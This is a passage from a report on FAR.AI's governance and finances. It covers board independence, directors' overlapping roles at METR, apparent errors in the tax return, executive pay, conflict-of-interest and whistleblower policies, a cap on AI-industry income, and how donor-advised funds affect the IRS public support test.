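The definition covers money that directors receive from the charity, not money they give to it, so a director can donate any amount and still count as independent. If Dustin Moskovitz joined FAR.AI's board and met these four conditions, FAR.AI could report him as an independent director. The count of two out of three suggests that most of the board had no personal financial stake in FAR.AI, but it is not evidence of independence from donors.

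### The directors' other posts

None of the directors' public biographies lists a job or board seat at Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Gleave has received fellowships from two of FAR.AI's supporters. An Open Philanthropy fellowship helped fund Gleave's PhD, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, and Schmidt Sciences named Gleave an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in November 2025 (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025)). Two months later, FAR.AI named Schmidt Sciences as one of its five principal supporters, and that support may have included the fellowship.

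Bernath is operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and led the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, from 2019 to 2024 (*Sawyer Bernath*). Chan works at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, according to METR's profile, *Lawrence Chan*. FAR.AI's profile, also titled *Lawrence Chan*, does not mention this job and describes Chan as a PhD candidate who used to work at Redwood Research.

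The omission matters because Gleave is on METR's board (METR's *Adam Gleave*). Chan helps oversee Gleave at FAR.AI, while Gleave helps oversee Chan's employer. Under IRS rules, two directors have a business relationship if one works for an organisation where the other is a director, even if that organisation is a charity.

FAR.AI reported in its 2024 return that none of its directors, officers or key employees had a family or business relationship with one another. Chan's job at METR began in January 2023, according to his biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS's *Lawrence Chan*). METR's 2024 return lists Gleave as an unpaid director, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. If METR employed Chan while Gleave was on its board that year, FAR.AI's answer appears to be wrong.

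This may have been an oversight, since a charity only has to make a reasonable effort to look for such relationships, for example by sending its directors a yearly questionnaire. The relationship is not improper in itself, and FAR.AI could have answered "yes" and still counted Chan as independent.

Gleave writes in *Adam Gleave* that he is also on the boards of the London Initiative for Safe AI and the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI's former sponsored project. His board seats bring useful knowledge of the field but also create competing duties. In SFF's 2025 round, for instance, he was responsible for the interests of two organisations seeking money from the same funder. FAR.AI and METR both received recommendations, and METR's came to $548,000, including a matching pledge (Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*).

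### Pay and oversight

The board sets the chief executive's pay. Gleave received $237,894 in 2024, including $8,563 in benefits, up 59% from $150,056 in the 2023 return. Karl Berzins, then chief operating officer, received $190,914, up 14%. The chief executive sets other staff members' pay, with board oversight.

FAR.AI reported that its board compared Gleave's pay with that of managers at nonprofits of similar size, field and location. METR is comparable in size, having spent $8.2 million in 2024 to FAR.AI's $8.6 million. Two people at METR had "CEO" in their titles that year, and each received about $250,000, including pay from a related organisation. Gleave's pay was slightly lower, so it does not look unusual for the field.

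FAR.AI answered "yes" to the form's question about how it set the chief executive's pay, which indicated that people with a conflict of interest took no part in the decision. Gleave therefore could not have voted, which left only Chan and Bernath. Under the form's rules, a director also has a conflict if the person whose pay is being set directs or controls the director's own employment. One seat on METR's board probably does not give Gleave that much control over Chan's job. But if Chan had stepped aside to be safe, Bernath would have decided alone.

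The board also reviews and approves the tax return before FAR.AI files it, although federal tax law does not require it to. The board's outside members work about an hour a week, so this review may be one of the main checks on the organisation's finances.

### Policies on the tax return

FAR.AI reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy in 2024 and required directors, officers and key employees to disclose their interests every year. It answered "no" when asked whether it regularly monitored and enforced the policy. It also had no policy on keeping and destroying documents.

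Federal tax law generally does not require any of these policies, although the IRS believes they help charities comply with the law. A "yes" means the board had adopted a policy for the whole organisation by the end of the year. It does not show how strict the policy was or whether anyone followed it. A "no" is also limited evidence, because FAR.AI might have handled every conflict well without a regular system for checking, and it had to keep records for tax purposes even without a retention policy.

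Even a perfectly enforced conflict-of-interest policy might not cover the conflicts most relevant to FAR.AI. For the form, the IRS defines a conflict of interest as a chance to benefit financially from a decision. This excludes competing duties to two organisations, such as Gleave's duties to FAR.AI and METR, unless the person has a material financial interest. FAR.AI's own policy may be broader, but it is not among the policies on FAR.AI's disclosure page.

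The answers can also contain mistakes. In its 2024 return, FAR.AI answered "no" when asked whether it had obtained independent audited financial statements, but "yes" when asked whether an independent accountant had audited its statements. The "no" is probably the error, because the return also gives totals from audited statements.

FAR.AI publishes its whistleblower policy in *We are committed to transparency*. Under the policy, employees who suspect illegal or fraudulent activity should tell their supervisor or the chief executive, or any board member if that would not be appropriate. Anyone who retaliates against them may be fired.

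The policy offers no outside contact, so an employee with a complaint about Gleave would have to take it to one of Gleave's fellow directors. It also covers only illegal or dishonest conduct. A researcher who thought FAR.AI had dropped a project to please a donor would probably have no claim under it.

### The cap on income from AI companies

FAR.AI's consulting policy has much stricter rules for AI companies than for donors. Income from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, can make up at most 10% of FAR.AI's total revenue in a year. FAR.AI charges these companies market rates where practical, so that donations do not subsidise them. Its leadership must approve every contract, but the policy does not require the board's approval.

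The policy also protects FAR.AI's right to publish. FAR.AI can delay publishing a security flaw until the developer has fixed it, but it promises not to withhold findings to protect a company from its competitors. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish insights from its work.

FAR.AI signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. If it publishes nothing about such a test, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problems or had agreed to keep them private. It promises never to sign an agreement that would limit its freedom to comment on publicly available models, and to state in its publications when paid consulting has informed the research.

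FAR.AI's earned revenue was 1.8% of its income in 2024, far below the cap. The cap leaves room for much more earned revenue because it rises with donations. Ten percent of FAR.AI's 2024 income was $2.43 million, more than its payroll of $2.26 million. The $12 million regranting grant alone probably raised the cap by $1.2 million, even though most of that money was for other researchers.

The cap could also be high one year and much lower the next, even if FAR.AI's work and its contracts with AI companies stayed the same, because FAR.AI may report a multi-year grant as income in a single year. A cap based on yearly spending would avoid most of this problem.

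An industry body of AI companies supports the AI Safety Fund. The fund's grants count towards the 10% cap if it acts on those companies' behalf, but may not if it chooses its grantees independently. The policy does not explain how to tell the difference. Given the size of its 2025 commitments, FAR.AI could probably accept a $1 million grant from the fund either way, but whether the grant counts would affect how much industry money FAR.AI appears to receive.

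The published policy sets no limit on how much a single philanthropic donor can give, and Open Philanthropy probably supplied about nine tenths of donations in 2024. Limiting each donor to half of that year's donations would have forced FAR.AI to turn down more than $18 million. Publishing the largest donor's share each year would cost almost nothing, but FAR.AI promises to disclose only the share of its revenue from consulting for AI companies.

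METR accepts donations from employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and requires these donations to make up less than half of its funding, according to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. FAR.AI's published policy has no similar rule for personal donations.

### The public support test

US tax law has a test for whether a charity relies on too few donors. Charities like FAR.AI must show that enough of their money comes from the public, or the IRS will treat them as private foundations, which face stricter rules and extra taxes. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the general public, government bodies and other public charities.

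A charity that falls short can still pass with at least 10% public support if other circumstances show that it is publicly supported. One of these is whether its board represents the broad interests of the public, so a small board drawn mostly from AI safety organisations might not help FAR.AI much.

New charities do not have to pass the test in their first five tax years, and FAR.AI ticked the box for this exemption in 2024. Its first year was 2022, so the test should first apply to its return for 2027.

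The test counts a private donor's gifts over the five years as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts from close relatives and companies the donor controls count towards the same limit. FAR.AI reported total support of $34.08 million for 2022 to 2024, which would make the limit about $682,000. That total seems to include earned revenue that the IRS instructions exclude, but removing it would lower the limit by only about $20,000.

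If all of a charity's support came directly from private donors, it would need at least 17 of them to reach one third. But the 2% limit generally does not apply to grants from other public charities, including those that run donor-advised funds. The effect is easiest to see with a single $12 million gift, measured against FAR.AI's reported support for 2022 to 2024:

| How the donor gives $12 million | Amount that counts as public support | Share of total support |
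|---|---|---|
| Directly | about $682,000 | 2% |
| Through a donor-advised fund | $12,000,000 | 35% |

The second route would be enough to pass the test without any other donors, so FAR.AI could pass while relying on one donor for most of its money. Open Philanthropy's $12 million for regranting probably took a similar route, as it seems to have reached FAR.AI through National Philanthropic Trust.

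Adler & Colvin's *IRS Provides Some Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds* illustrates this feature of the test with a charity that has only one donor. The charity is a private foundation if the donor gives directly, but a public charity if the donor gives all the money through a donor-advised fund. In a 2017 notice, the IRS and the Treasury said they were considering a change to stop donors from using these funds to avoid the rules for private foundations. The 2025 instructions still exempt grants from public charities from the 2% limit, with no exception for donor-advised funds.

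Whether FAR.AI passes the public support test may therefore depend on how Coefficient Giving's recent grants reach it. If Good Ventures directly pays the $35.3 million awarded in 2025, almost none of it will count as public support, and the test will be harder for FAR.AI to pass. If the money comes through a donor-advised fund, all of it will generally count.
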